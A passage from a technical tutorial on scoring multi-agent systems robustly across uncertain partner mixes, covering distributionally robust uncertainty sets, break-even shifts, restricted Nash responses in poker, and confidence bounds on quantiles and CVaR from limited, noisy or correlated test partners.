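1. Take a share ε of encounters away from the partner type with the highest score, moving on to the next highest if that type runs out.
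2. Give the whole share to the type with the lowest score.
3. Compute the mean.

For Agent A at ε = 0.10, a tenth of encounters moves from partners with whom it scores 90 to saboteurs, with whom it scores 4. Its mean falls by 0.10 × 86 = 8.6, from 73.2 to 64.6. Agent B scores 70 with its best partners, unconditional cooperators, and 10 with its worst, saboteurs, so its mean falls by 0.10 × 60 = 6.0, to 54.0. Agent C's mean falls to 61.4. Each final mean equals (1 − ε) times the CVaR at level 1 − ε plus ε times the minimum score, because removing the best share ε of encounters leaves the worst 1 − ε.

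**Contamination** assumes that a share 1 − ε of encounters follows the estimated mix and the rest could be with anyone. The robust score is (1 − ε) times the mean plus ε times the minimum. At ε = 0.10 this gives 66.3 for A, 55.0 for B and 62.6 for C. These scores are slightly higher than under total variation because the encounters reassigned to the worst type are taken from all types in proportion, instead of only from the best. This set suits an operator who expects most traffic to resemble the pilot but knows nothing about the rest.

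**Chi-squared distance** adds up, over all types, the squared change in share divided by the estimated share. Moving ten percentage points from reciprocators to saboteurs gives 0.01/0.50 + 0.01/0.05 = 0.22, while moving them to exploiters gives only 0.12, because exploiters were more common to begin with. Kuhn and colleagues prove that the squared change in the mean, divided by the variance of the scores, can never exceed this distance. If the distance is at most ρ, the mean therefore can't fall below:

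mean − √ρ × standard deviation of the partner scores

The standard deviations are 29.4 for A, 14.6 for B and 22.4 for C. At ρ = 0.10 the robust scores are 63.9, 55.4 and 62.5. The formula is exact only when ρ is small, because the worst mix lowers the shares of high-scoring partners in proportion to how far their scores are above the mean, and a large ρ would require some negative shares. For these three agents the formula holds up to a ρ of about 2.1. Published radii need checking before reuse because some papers, including *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018), put a factor of one half in front of the distance, so the same set of mixes has half the ρ.

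**Kullback–Leibler divergence** is the sum of q × log(q/w), where w is the estimated share and q the new one. A general formula that Duchi and Namkoong use for sets of this kind reduces here to a search over one positive number, λ:

robust score = the maximum over λ of [ −λ × log(sum of w × exp(−s/λ)) − λρ ]

In the worst mix, each partner type's share is its estimated share multiplied by exp(−s/λ), where s is the agent's score with that type, then rescaled so the shares add up to one. This raises the shares of types with low scores. For Agent A at ρ = 0.10, the best λ is about 77. Exploiters rise from 10% to 21% of encounters and saboteurs from 5% to 11%, and A's mean score falls to 58.8, which is its robust score. B's robust score is 52.5 and C's is 58.3.

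**Wasserstein distance**, or optimal transport, also takes account of how different the partner types are from each other. Moving a share of encounters from one type to another adds that share times the distance between the two types to a total, and the set contains every mix that can be reached with a total within a chosen limit. Suppose the five types stand in a row, one step apart, in the order unconditional cooperators, reciprocators, erratic partners, exploiters, saboteurs. With a limit of 0.10, Agent A's mean falls most when ten percentage points of encounters move from erratic partners to exploiters, which lowers it by 5 points to 68.2. The same change lowers C's mean to 66.2. B's mean falls most, to 57.2, when all its exploiters become saboteurs.

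These worst mixes are plausible. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) reports a numerical test in which Wasserstein sets also produced more realistic worst cases than sets based on a relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The weakness is that somebody has to choose the distance between partner types, such as an exploiter and a saboteur, and the score depends on that choice.

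**A cap on growth** allows any mix in which no type's share is more than 1/α times its estimate. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025) states the standard result that the lowest mean over this set is CVaR at level α. With α = 10%, the worst allowed mix for Agent A is half saboteurs, up from 5%, and half exploiters. A's mean under that mix is (4 + 10)/2 = 7, which is the CVaR found earlier. CVaR is therefore both a worst-group average and a lower bound on the mean for every mix within the cap. A's CVaR at the 50% level is 56.4, so its mean is at least 56.4 as long as no partner type becomes more than twice as common as estimated.

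### The shape of the set can change the ranking

As each set grows, the lead passes from A to B, in some cases by way of C:

| Uncertainty set | A leads | C leads | B leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation, ε | up to 0.47 | never | above 0.47 |
| Contamination, ε | up to 0.69 | never | above 0.69 |
| Chi-squared, ρ | up to 0.27 | 0.27 to 1.5 | above 1.5 |
| Kullback–Leibler, ρ | up to 0.14 | 0.14 to 0.57 | above 0.57 |
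| Wasserstein, budget in steps | up to 0.27 | 0.27 to 1.2 | above 1.2 |
| Largest growth of any type | up to 1.8 times | 1.8 to 3.0 times | above 3.0 times |

Under total variation and contamination, the entire shift goes to saboteurs, with whom C scores 0 and A scores 4, so C never overtakes A. The other four sets penalize or rule out putting the entire shift on one rare type, so part of it goes to exploiters, with whom C scores 30 and A only 10. The first two rows are more useful to an operator who expects one type of attacker to arrive in large numbers. The other four are a better guide if every kind of hostile behaviour is likely to become more common.

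Radii from different rows aren't directly comparable, but some can be converted safely. An earlier review, *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), points out that a total variation set can replace several of the others. Total variation is never more than half the square root of the chi-squared distance, or the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A guarantee at ε = 0.10 therefore covers every mix with a chi-squared distance of up to 0.04 or a divergence of up to 0.02. Converting in the other direction requires a known minimum share for rare types, because adding a few saboteurs to a mix that had almost none produces a small total variation but a very large chi-squared distance.

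### Break-even shifts

An evaluator can also fix the lowest acceptable mean and report the smallest shift in the partner mix that would reach it, instead of fixing a radius and reporting a score. Under total variation, this break-even shift is the mean minus the threshold, divided by the gap between the best and worst scores, provided the best-scoring partner type has at least that much probability. With a threshold of 60, the shift is 13.2/86, or about 0.15, for Agent A and 9.6/82, or about 0.12, for C. For B it is 0, because B's mean is exactly 60.

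A break-even shift is easier than a robust score to discuss with people who know the deployment. They may have no view about ε, but they can say whether saboteurs might plausibly rise from 5% to 20% of encounters, replacing well-disposed partners, which is what a shift of 0.15 means for A.

Choosing between two agents requires comparing their scores with the same partners, because only one mix will occur. The first row of the last table instead compares A's mean under A's worst mix with C's mean under C's worst mix. A beats C by 8 points with reciprocators, 10 with unconditional cooperators and 4 with saboteurs, and trails by 4 with erratic partners and 20 with exploiters. On average A is 3.6 points ahead. Each percentage point that moves from unconditional cooperators to exploiters reduces this lead by 0.3 points, so a shift of 0.12 removes it. C can therefore be the better choice after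 a fairly modest change, even though A has the higher robust score at every ε up to 0.47. B would overtake A only after a shift of about 0.25, from reciprocators to exploiters.

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Which LLM for Which Work?*, apply the same reasoning to a company that assigns language models to different kinds of work within a budget. They call a decision settled if it stays optimal under every table of scores that the evidence allows, and define its stability radius as the largest error in the scores that leaves it unchanged. To check a decision, they lower the chosen models' scores as far as the evidence permits, raise all the others, and solve the problem again. With the evaluator error they measured in real data, 1 of 210 cases was settled. They treat the scores as uncertain but the mix of work as known, so the result is weak evidence about partner mixes. It does suggest that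 evaluators should expect many comparisons to remain unsettled.

### Setting the radius

Duchi and Namkoong call the right choice of distance and radius an important open question. They do distinguish a radius that covers sampling error, which can shrink as the data grow, from one that covers real change in the population, which has to stay fixed. For partner mixes, it helps to divide real change further into ordinary drift and deliberate targeting.

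Sampling error can be calculated. Suppose the estimated mix comes from n independent logged encounters, sorted into k types. The expected absolute error in the share of a type with true share w is at most the square root of w(1 − w)/n. Adding these up over the types and halving the result gives an expected total variation of at most:

½ × √((k − 1)/n)

For 500 encounters and five types, this is ½ × √(4/500), or about 0.045. It limits the average error, so the error in a single log can be larger. Replacing one encounter changes the distance by at most 1/500, so McDiarmid's inequality gives a radius of about 0.10 with 95% confidence. A chi-squared test gives a tighter but approximate radius. The test's 95% cutoff for five types is 9.49, and dividing it by 500 gives a ρ of 0.019, which corresponds to a total variation of at most 0.07.

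If sampling error is the only concern, using the chi-squared set directly is better. At ρ = 0.019, it gives Agent A a robust score of about 69.2, compared with 67.2 and 64.6 for the total variation sets at ε = 0.07 and ε = 0.10. The total variation sets include mixes that are very unlikely given the 500 encounters, such as one with three times as many saboteurs.

These figures assume independent encounters and correct labels. If the 500 encounters come from 50 people who returned ten times each, the number of independent observations is closer to 50, and the expected error can be about three times as large. If 4% of the encounters are labelled with the wrong type, the estimated mix can be off by a further 0.04.

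Drift has to be estimated from evidence about change. As a heuristic, Duchi and Namkoong suggest splitting the data non-randomly and using the differences between the parts as a stand-in for future change. An evaluator could split the log by month, region or sales channel and measure the total variation between the parts. Part of each difference will be sampling noise, especially if the parts are small. If the log covers only quiet months, the largest difference will understate the change a busy month can bring.

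Targeting is harder to estimate because hostile partners respond to the agent. People who discover that Agent A can be exploited will come back and may tell others. A simple way to set the radius is to estimate how much hostile encounters might grow while everything else stays the same. If exploiters and saboteurs double their visits, their combined share rises from 15% to 26%, a shift of 0.11. If they visit five times as often as they originally did, their share rises to 47%, a shift of 0.32.

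Total variation satisfies the triangle inequality, so allowances for different shifts can be added. Allowances of 0.07 for sampling error, 0.05 for drift and 0.11 for a doubling of hostile visits give a radius of 0.23. Agent A's break-even shift of 0.15 is larger than the first two allowances combined (0.12) but smaller than all three, and its robust score at a radius of 0.23 is 53.4. Chi-squared distances and Kullback–Leibler divergences can't be added in this way.

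When an evaluator can describe the feared change this precisely, the mean under that change is more informative than a robust score with a larger radius. With five times as many hostile visits, in the same proportions as before, the means are 48.8 for A, 48.3 for B and 51.0 for C, which puts C first. The robust scores at ε = 0.32 are about 46, 41 and 43, which puts A first. These scores are calculated as if every new hostile partner were a saboteur, although the scenario has twice as many exploiters as saboteurs.

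Using one radius for every agent can also favour the agent that attracts attackers. Exploiters gain little from B, so they have more reason to return to A. If the evaluator expects them to do so, A's radius needs a larger allowance for targeting than B's.

### Opponents who may depart from the model

Contamination has also been the basis for designing agents. A poker player who has studied an opponent can play the best response to the opponent's observed habits, but this may fail badly if the opponent has changed. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, proposed a compromise called the restricted Nash response. The opponent follows the model with probability p. With probability 1 − p it is free to play anything, and it knows the agent's strategy. The agent's best strategy against this opponent maximises:

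p × (score against the model) + (1 − p) × (score against the worst possible opponent)

This is the contamination score with ε = 1 − p, except that the minimum covers every possible opponent instead of only the tested ones. That minimum can be computed in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, because standard equilibrium-finding methods also find the worst opponent. Johanson and colleagues add a hidden chance event at the start of the game that decides whether the opponent must follow the model in that hand. They then solve the modified game as usual. They also prove that no strategy with an equal or better worst case does better against the model than theirs, so varying p gives the best available trade-offs between performance against the model and worst-case performance.

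They tested the method on two-player limit Texas Hold'em. The full game has about 9 × 10¹⁷ states, so they worked out strategies in a simplified version with about 6 × 10⁹ and then played them in the full game. For each of seven existing programs they built a model, typically from 5 million observed hands, and computed both a best response and a restricted Nash response. They chose p so that the worst possible opponent in the simplified game could win only about 100 units per hand from the restricted response, where a unit is a thousandth of a small bet. A player who always folds loses 750 units per hand. Each strategy then played all seven programs and a near-equilibrium program, which tries to be unexploitable and uses no model. Results for three of the modelled programs and the near-equilibrium player were:

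| Strategy | Against the modelled program | Worst of the eight results | Average of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | 2,170 | −701 | −142 |
| Restricted response to A60 | 582 | −45 | 78 |
| Best response to PsOpti4 | 137 | −231 | −129 |
| Restricted response to PsOpti4 | 85 | −23 | 43 |
| Best response to S1239 | 106 | −89 | 3 |
| Restricted response to S1239 | 111 | −20 | 59 |
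| Near-equilibrium | no model | 0 | 56 |

A60 is a weak program, and the near-equilibrium player beats it by 93, but the best responses to the six other programs all lost to A60. The restricted responses lost far less against opponents they were not designed for. In exchange, they gave up most of the possible winnings from A60, though much less against stronger programs. The near-equilibrium player's worst result is still better than any other player's worst result, and only four of the seven restricted responses beat its average. The gain from using a model therefore depends on how likely the agent is to meet the modelled opponent or one like it.

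Johanson and colleagues also tested against opponents that nobody had modelled, two independently developed programs from a 2006 competition. They matched these programs against players that switched among four counter-strategies according to how well each was doing. The player with restricted responses won more from the two programs than the near-equilibrium program did, while the player with best responses did poorly. This result is the most relevant for an evaluator because it shows a margin for error in the model helping against opponents outside the model, though two programs are a small sample.

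*Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) extends the method to games too large to solve in advance. It also describes data-biased responses, which replace the single p with a separate one for each of the opponent's decisions, so that the agent relies on the model more where there are more observations. The same idea would suit a partner mix in which some types' shares are much better known than others. The paper also points out that the method doesn't require knowing what the opponent wants, since the unrestricted part of the opponent minimises the agent's score. The method can therefore be used in games where interests only partly conflict.

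Milec and colleagues designed their own method to exploit habits that appear late in the game, which earlier programs missed because they looked only a few moves ahead and assumed perfect play after that. In a tiny version of Battleships, the opponent always shot at the top left corner last. The earlier method won 25% of games when it looked one or two moves ahead, and theirs won all of them. In a small poker game, their method won 2.3 units instead of 1 from one predictable opponent and 4.2 instead of 1 from another, but against 1,000 random opponents the averages were almost the same, 2.54 and 2.48. These comparisons used p = 1, which means trusting the model of the opponent completely. When p was between 0.2 and 1, their method came close to the exact restricted response.

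### Partners missing from the estimate

A partner type with a true share of 0.2% has a 37% chance of not appearing in 500 logged encounters. If the estimate gives it a share of zero, no mix in a set based on chi-squared distance, Kullback–Leibler divergence or a cap on growth will include it, because all three depend on the ratio of the new share to the old. Treating each person as a separate type makes this worse, because with a log of 24 people, every mix in the set gives everyone else a share of zero, however large the radius. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) notes that Kullback–Leibler sets built around a sample typically have zero probability of containing the true distribution.

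Total variation and contamination can allow an unseen partner type a share of the mix, but the calculation then needs a score for that type. If scores have a known floor, the evaluator can use that. With a floor of 0, Agent A's robust score at ε = 0.10 drops only from 64.6 to 64.2. If an unseen partner could push the score to −1,000, the robust score drops to about −36, and the guarantee then depends mostly on the floor.

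Another approach is to assume that similar partners produce similar scores. If the score changes by at most L for each unit of distance between partners, then within a Wasserstein budget of δ the mean can fall by at most L × δ, even if some of the partners are new. Villin and colleagues prove a result that supplies such an L. They measure the distance between two partners by comparing, in each situation, the probabilities with which they choose each action. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences in the situation where that sum is largest, so for a single partner it runs from 0 to 2. If every partner in deployment is within a distance d of some tested partner, they call the tested partners a net for the deployed ones, and the score with any deployed partner differs from the score with its nearest tested partner by less than:

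d × T² × r / 2

T is the number of steps in an episode and r is the largest reward in a single step. So the minimum over all deployed partners is lower than the minimum over the tested ones by less than this amount. Regret can rise by up to twice as much, because the best attainable score may change too. Villin and colleagues add that the net gives no stronger guarantee for the average than for the minimum, since all the deployed partners might resemble the worst tested one. An evaluator who also knows roughly how many deployed partners are near each tested one can get a stronger guarantee by subtracting the same amount from a robust score over the tested partners.

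The bound is very loose. Where rewards are never negative, an episode's total lies between 0 and T × r, so two scores can't differ by more than T × r. The lemma therefore adds information only when d is below 2/T, which is 0.1 for an episode of 20 steps and 0.002 for one of 1,000. The bound doesn't help even in the three-round prisoner's dilemma in their experiments, which used a distance of 0.5. The bound there is 11.25, and the most cautious agent's lowest score with the tested partners was 3, so the lemma guarantees only a score above −8.25 in a game where scores are never negative. The printed proof also omits a term. Restoring it changes T² to T(T + 1) and raises the bound to 15, the entire range of possible scores.

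A tighter bound is possible. In any situation, two partners at distance d can be treated as choosing the same action with probability at least 1 − d/2. The agent's results with the two partners are identical until their episodes diverge, and the chance that this has happened by step t is at most 1 − (1 − d/2)ᵗ. If rewards are never negative, the two scores therefore differ by at most r times the sum of these chances over all steps. This bound never exceeds T × r, and for small distances it is about half the original bound.

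Even this bound has to grow quickly with the length of the episode, because small differences between partners can have large effects. In a 100-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, a tit-for-tat partner that defects by mistake in 5% of the rounds in which it should cooperate is at a distance of 0.10 from ordinary tit-for-tat. An agent that always cooperates scores 400 with the ordinary partner and 380 with the error-prone one. A grim reciprocator also scores 400 with the ordinary partner, but it averages about 160 with the error-prone one, because it defects for the rest of the episode after the first mistake, which comes after about 20 rounds. The original bound allows a loss of 2,500, five times the range of possible scores. The tighter one allows 406, and the grim reciprocator's actual loss is 240.

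Neither bound is useful in practice for agents that talk to people if an action is a whole message. Two customers who want the same thing will almost never write the same sentence, so the distance between them is close to the maximum of 2. The evaluator could group messages by meaning, as offers, threats or refusals, but this works only if the agent responds the same way to different wordings, which would need testing.

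It is more useful to measure the effect directly by adding occasional slips, delays or changes of tone to each tested partner and recording how far the score falls. Villin and colleagues did something similar with 512 random variants of their nine training partners, and the lowest score of their most cautious agent did not change. But random variants are unlikely to include the most damaging one, so supporting a claim about the minimum score still requires a deliberate search.

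## Estimating the summaries from few partners and noisy episodes

The formulas for these summaries assume an exact score for every kind of partner. In practice, an evaluator tests a limited number of partners and episodes. Testing too few partners usually makes the low end of the scores look better than it is, while running too few episodes makes it look worse.

Suppose an evaluator draws ten partners at random from the running example's mix and measures Agent B's score with each of them perfectly. In 40% of such draws, the ten include a saboteur and B's lowest score is 10. In another 40%, they include an exploiter but no saboteur, and the lowest score is 38. In the remaining 20%, the lowest score is at least 58. With ten partners, CVaR at 10% is the lowest score, which averages about 31 over many such tests, compared with B's true CVaR of 24.

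### How many partners a quantile claim needs

If the test partners are drawn independently from the partner mix, the agent's lowest score across n partners is a lower confidence bound on its true quantile at level α, with confidence of at least 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. Partners with scores at or below the quantile make up at least a share α of the mix, so the chance that the agent scores above the quantile is at most 1 − α with one random partner and at most (1 − α)ⁿ with all n. Otherwise, the lowest score is at or below the quantile. At the 10% level, 95% confidence takes 29 partners, because 0.9²⁸ is 0.052 and 0.9²⁹ is 0.047.

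| Quantile level | Lowest score, 95% confidence | Second-lowest score, 95% confidence | Lowest score, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 partners | 46 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 459 |

The statistician Samuel Wilks published this method in 1941. *Sample Size Determination Under Selection Bias* (2026) explains that it works for any distribution of scores because the share of the population between two ranked observations follows the same known law for all of them. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) gives the general rule for using the second-lowest score, the third-lowest and so on, and notes that the method is often more cautious than necessary because ranks are whole numbers. With 100 partners, for example, the fifth-lowest score is the highest that qualifies as a 95% bound on the 10% quantile, but its actual confidence is 97.6%.

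Nuclear engineers use the same reasoning to show that a reactor stays within its limits. They run a simulation 59 times and treat the most extreme result as a bound on the 95% quantile. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) reports the results of repeating this procedure 1,000 times with simulated data. About 940 of the extremes were beyond the true quantile, as the theory predicts. But each new set of 59 had a more extreme result than the previous set about half the time, and the paper warns that the method doesn't rule out rare violations of a safety limit. Likewise, the agent's worst score with 59 partners is a bound on a quantile, not a floor, because a second group of 59 has an even chance of containing a partner with whom the agent does worse than with anyone in the first group.

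A good agent can easily fail such a test. Agent B averages less than 30 only with saboteurs, who make up 5% of its encounters, so it is true that such partners make up at most 10%. A test with 29 partners supports that claim only if none of them is a saboteur, which has a 23% chance of happening. A test with 100 partners allows up to four saboteurs, and B has a 44% chance of passing it.

### Minima from tests of different sizes

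On average, a share 1/(n + 1) of the mix lies below the lowest of n scores. The lowest of 24 scores is therefore roughly a 4% quantile, and the lowest of 240 is roughly a 0.4% quantile. If one developer reports the lowest of 24 scores and another reports the lowest of 240, the comparison favours the developer who tested fewer partners. The second developer can fix this by drawing many random groups of 24 from the 240 partners and averaging each group's lowest score.

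Random sampling alone cannot give a lower bound on the agent's true minimum score, however many partners are tested. The sample can always miss a rare partner type, and the other scores don't show how badly the agent would do with it. A larger sample reduces the share of the partner mix that could give the agent a score below the lowest one observed, but never to zero. Bounding the minimum requires additional information, such as a known floor on the scores, a complete list of partners, or a proven limit on how much the score can differ between similar partners.

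### Confidence bounds for CVaR

CVaR depends on how low the scores in the tail go, so a bound on it also needs some assumption about the worst possible score. In *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk*, Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues (2018) give quantile bounds that hold for any tail, but their CVaR bounds require extreme results to become rare quickly if scores have no floor. With a floor, the assumptions are mild. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees*, point out that some standard bounds require only a limit on how low scores can go and allow scores to cluster.

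A common starting point is the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. For any score x, the sample gives an estimate of the share of partners who score x or less. The inequality limits how far the true share can exceed the estimate, for every x at once. With probability 1 − δ, the excess is at most:

ε = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, turn this into a CVaR bound that is easy to interpret. Rewritten for scores, it is:

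CVaR at level α ≥ (ε/α) × the lowest possible score + (1 − ε/α) × the sample's CVaR at level α − ε

The bound assigns the lowest possible score to a share ε of the mix and fills the rest of the tail with the lowest observed scores. With 100 partners and 95% confidence, ε is 0.12, which is more than the whole tail at α = 0.10, so the bound is just the lowest possible score, which the evaluator already knew. With 1,000 partners, ε is 0.039, and 39% of the tail still gets that score. If Agent B's sample matched its true mix exactly, its bound would then be 9.3, compared with an estimate of 24. If scores could go down to −1,000, the bound would be about −378. The bound is uninformative with fewer than 150 partners at the 10% level, 600 at 5%, or about 15,000 at 1%.

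*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) gives a simpler but looser rule. If the shares are off by at most ε at every score, CVaR is off by at most ε/α times the range of possible scores. The rule also covers errors in an estimated partner mix. On a scale from 0 to 100, an error of 0.02 in total variation can change CVaR at 10% by up to 20 points.

A single DKW calculation covers every summary. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, use it to bound quantiles, CVaR and other measures from the same simulations, without dividing the permitted error among them. Their results also show that CVaR is much harder to estimate precisely than a quantile. In 100 runs of a coupon-collecting process, the 30% quantile of the number of draws was 10, with an interval from 9 to 11. CVaR at 30% was 8.9, with an interval from 4.6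 to 10.1. With 1,000 runs, the CVaR interval was still 7.3 to 9.2.

The DKW bound is loose in the tail because it allows the same error across the whole distribution. In a sample of 100 partners, the standard error of a share is 5 percentage points if the true share is 50%, but only 2.2 points if it is 5%. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson, 2020) describes bounds that use this difference. Their error is proportional to 1/√(αn), where αn is the expected number of partners in the tail, so 100 partners at α = 0.10 provide about ten useful observations. Moving from the 10% level to the 1% level then takes ten times as many partners for the same precision, compared with a hundred times as many under the DKW bound. The paper's own bound also becomes tighter when the observed tail losses are small, which helps when evaluating an agent that rarely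 does much harm.

Even Wilks's reasoning gives a better CVaR bound than DKW for a small test. With 100 partners, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the agent would score below its lowest observed score with less than 3% of the mix. At worst, 30% of the tail is at the floor and the rest is at the lowest observed score. For Agent B, with a floor of 0 and a lowest score of 10, this gives a bound of 7, compared with 0 from DKW.

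With 1,000 partners, the evaluator could split the 5% chance of error between two limits, one on the share of partners below the lowest score and one on the share below a threshold of 35 chosen beforehand. If 50 of the partners were saboteurs, these limits would be about 0.4% and 6.5%, and B's bound would be about 18, twice the DKW figure.

### Quantile Risk Control and its successor

Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022) do this systematically in *Quantile Risk Control*. They sort the results and, for each one, calculate a limit on how much of the population could be worse. All the limits hold simultaneously with the chosen confidence. They then build the most pessimistic distribution that the limits allow and calculate the quantile, CVaR or mean from it. Their preferred limits come from the Berk–Jones statistic, which allows less error in the tail than in the middle. A truncated version ignores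 the ranks outside the tail and further tightens the limits within it.

One test of the bounds used an image-labelling task with losses from 0 to 1, at 95% confidence. A band of constant width, like the DKW one, guaranteed a CVaR of at most 0.97. Berk–Jones lowered this limit to 0.45, and the truncated version lowered it to 0.42. The actual CVaR on new images was about 0.21, half the best guarantee. An evaluator who compares several agents must also divide the permitted probability of error by the number of agents. For A, B and C together, this raises the number of partners needed for a 10% quantile claim from 29 to 39.

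The limits cover the whole distribution, so the guarantee still holds if an auditor later asks for a different summary. But the evaluator should choose the main summary in advance.

*Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2026) reduces the remaining slack by bounding the summary for a fixed number of future cases. Suppose n tested partners and m future ones come from the same population. The sorted test scores mark out n + 1 gaps, including those below the lowest and above the highest. Before testing, every way of distributing the m future partners among the gaps is equally likely. For each of these arrangements, or a random sample of them, the method gives each future partner the worst score in its gap and computes the summary. It then sets the bound so that only a share δ of the arrangements give a worse summary.

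Shi and colleagues used 200 cases to set a limit for the next 500, with a CVaR target of 0.4 for the worst 20% and a required confidence of 90%:

| Task | Gap between target and actual CVaR: truncated Berk–Jones | Gap: new method | Trials in which the new method met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding polyps in medical images | 0.32 | 0.12 | 93.5% |
| Labelling objects in images | 0.33 | 0.08 | 95.9% |
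| Recognising emotions in text | 0.34 | 0.14 | 92.5% |

A smaller gap means less unnecessary caution. A third method, which relies on a large-sample approximation, met the target in only about 84% of trials, so such approximations are risky with 200 partners. A bound on the next 500 partners suits a claim about the first three months of a deployment better than a bound on an infinite population. Like the other bounds, it assumes that future partners come from the same mix as the tested ones.

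### Noise in each partner's score

The second source of error is chance within the episodes. Suppose an agent's true score is 50 with each of forty partners, and the measured scores have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5. The lowest measured score will average about 39 and the lowest tenth about 41.5, although the true value of both is 50. Errors of this size are common. If each episode is equally likely to score 0 or 100, the evaluator needs 100 episodes per partner to bring the standard deviation down to 5. Running 400 episodes with each partner would halve it and raise the expected minimum to about 44.6.

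This bias makes a safety claim more cautious, but it also makes comparisons between agents unfair. An agent tested with fewer episodes per partner, or one whose results vary more, looks worse in the tail than it is. The bias also inflates worst-case regret, and it can lead developers to work for weeks on a problem with a partner whose few episodes happened to go badly.

One remedy is to run a first round with every partner and then spend the remaining episodes on those near the bottom, since only their scores affect the tail. Pooling the two rounds leaves part of the bias, because those partners' low first-round scores were partly bad luck. Using only the second-round episodes removes that problem. In the example, the four lowest scorers would average 50 in the second round.

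When partners differ, however, the four that looked worst may not actually be the worst, so the fresh average tends to be too high. The first-round average tends to be too low, so reporting both gives a rough range for the true value.

Shrinkage is another remedy. The evaluator moves each measured score towards the overall average, keeping a fraction of the difference equal to:

variance between partners / (variance between partners + error variance)

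If the true standard deviation between partners is 10 and the standard error of each score is 5, shrinkage keeps 100/125, or 0.8, of each score's distance from the average. With an average of 50, a measured score of 20 becomes 26. This improves the individual estimates but makes the partners look too similar. If the true scores are normally distributed, their worst tenth averages 32.5. The raw measurements give 30.4, which is too pessimistic, and the shrunken ones give 34.3, which is too optimistic. Shrinkage also works poorly when the population contains a few saboteurs, because it pulls their scores towards those of ordinary partners. Shrinking towards the average for each partner type distorts the scores less.

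For a safety claim, an evaluator can avoid these corrections by using a lower confidence bound for each partner instead of the measured score. Suppose the evaluator wants 95% confidence in a lower bound on the 10% quantile. With 31 partners, Wilks's method has an error probability of just under 4%, which leaves 1% for errors in all the measurements together, or about 0.03% for each partner. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, then puts each partner's lower bound 20 points below the measured score after 100 episodes and 6 points below it after 1,000. If every partner's measured score is at least 50 after 100 episodes, the evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that the quantile is at least 30.

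In *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) prove a more flexible version for agents that face many tasks, which can stand for partners here. Their certificate allows some tasks to fall below the threshold and some of the individual bounds to be wrong. They tested it on simulated robots and navigation tasks, in one case with 200 tasks and 1,000 episodes each. The certified shares were never higher than those measured in 10 million episodes, and were usually close to them. More episodes raise the bound for each task, but only more tasks reduce the uncertainty about untested ones.

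Extra episodes with the same partner help even less for claims about a single episode. Schnitzer and colleagues note that such claims require independent pairs of a task and an episode, and repeated episodes in one task are not independent. To show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of encounters end in disaster, an evaluator needs 299 episodes without a disaster, each with a separately drawn partner. Ten episodes with each of thirty partners would not be enough.

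### Partners built on the same base model

Test partners are often language models with different instructions, and many of them share a base model. If all the partners built on one base model treat the agent the same way, they count as a single draw. Sixty partners built on six base models would then give only 47% confidence (1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47) in a claim about the 10% quantile, compared with 99.8% for sixty independent partners.

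The overlap is usually only partial. For an average score, the effective number of partners is n / (1 + (k − 1)r), where n is the number of partners, k is the number per base model, and r is the correlation between the agent's scores with two partners of the same base. With sixty partners, ten per base and r = 0.5, the effective number is about 11.

Using models from different companies may not solve this. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. Correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 are typical among human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that on three of four sets of estimation questions, combining 14 or 15 small models hardly reduced their shared error, whereas independent errors would have shrunk almost fourfold.

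The evidence on shared origins is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially higher correlations between models that share a developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models. The study of small models could not distinguish same-family pairs from other pairs.

These studies measure wrong answers to questions, which is weak evidence about how models bargain or cooperate. An evaluator can learn more from the agent's own score table by comparing how much scores vary between base models with how much they vary among partners that share a base model. If only a few base models are in wide use, the evaluator can test them all and draw the instructions at random, but should then state which models the claim covers.

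### Random partners and partners found by search

All of these bounds depend on random sampling, so they don't apply to partners found by a deliberate search. If a search finds a partner with whom the agent scores at most x, then the true minimum is also at most x. This upper limit is often much lower than the one a random sample would give, but the search doesn't show how common such partners are.

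Combining random partners with partners found by search produces numbers with no clear meaning. If an evaluator adds five partners found by search to 95 random ones, CVaR at 5% will probably be the average score with those five. It will reflect how thorough the search was rather than how the agent fares in the worst twentieth of encounters. Reporting the two groups separately avoids this.

Once a search has uncovered a behaviour, the evaluator can estimate its share of encounters by counting how often it appears in a random sample of the logs. If it appears in none of 3,000 independent encounters, its share is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. That could still mean up to 100 cases in 100,000 encounters.

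Noise also distorts search results, more severely than it distorts random samples, because a search picks the lowest score among many candidates. If 1,000 candidate partners are equally harmless and each score has a measurement error of 5 points, the lowest score will still be about 16 points below the true value. The evaluator should retest the lowest-scoring partner with fresh episodes before reporting it as dangerous.

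### Choosing a small set of test partners with RPOSST

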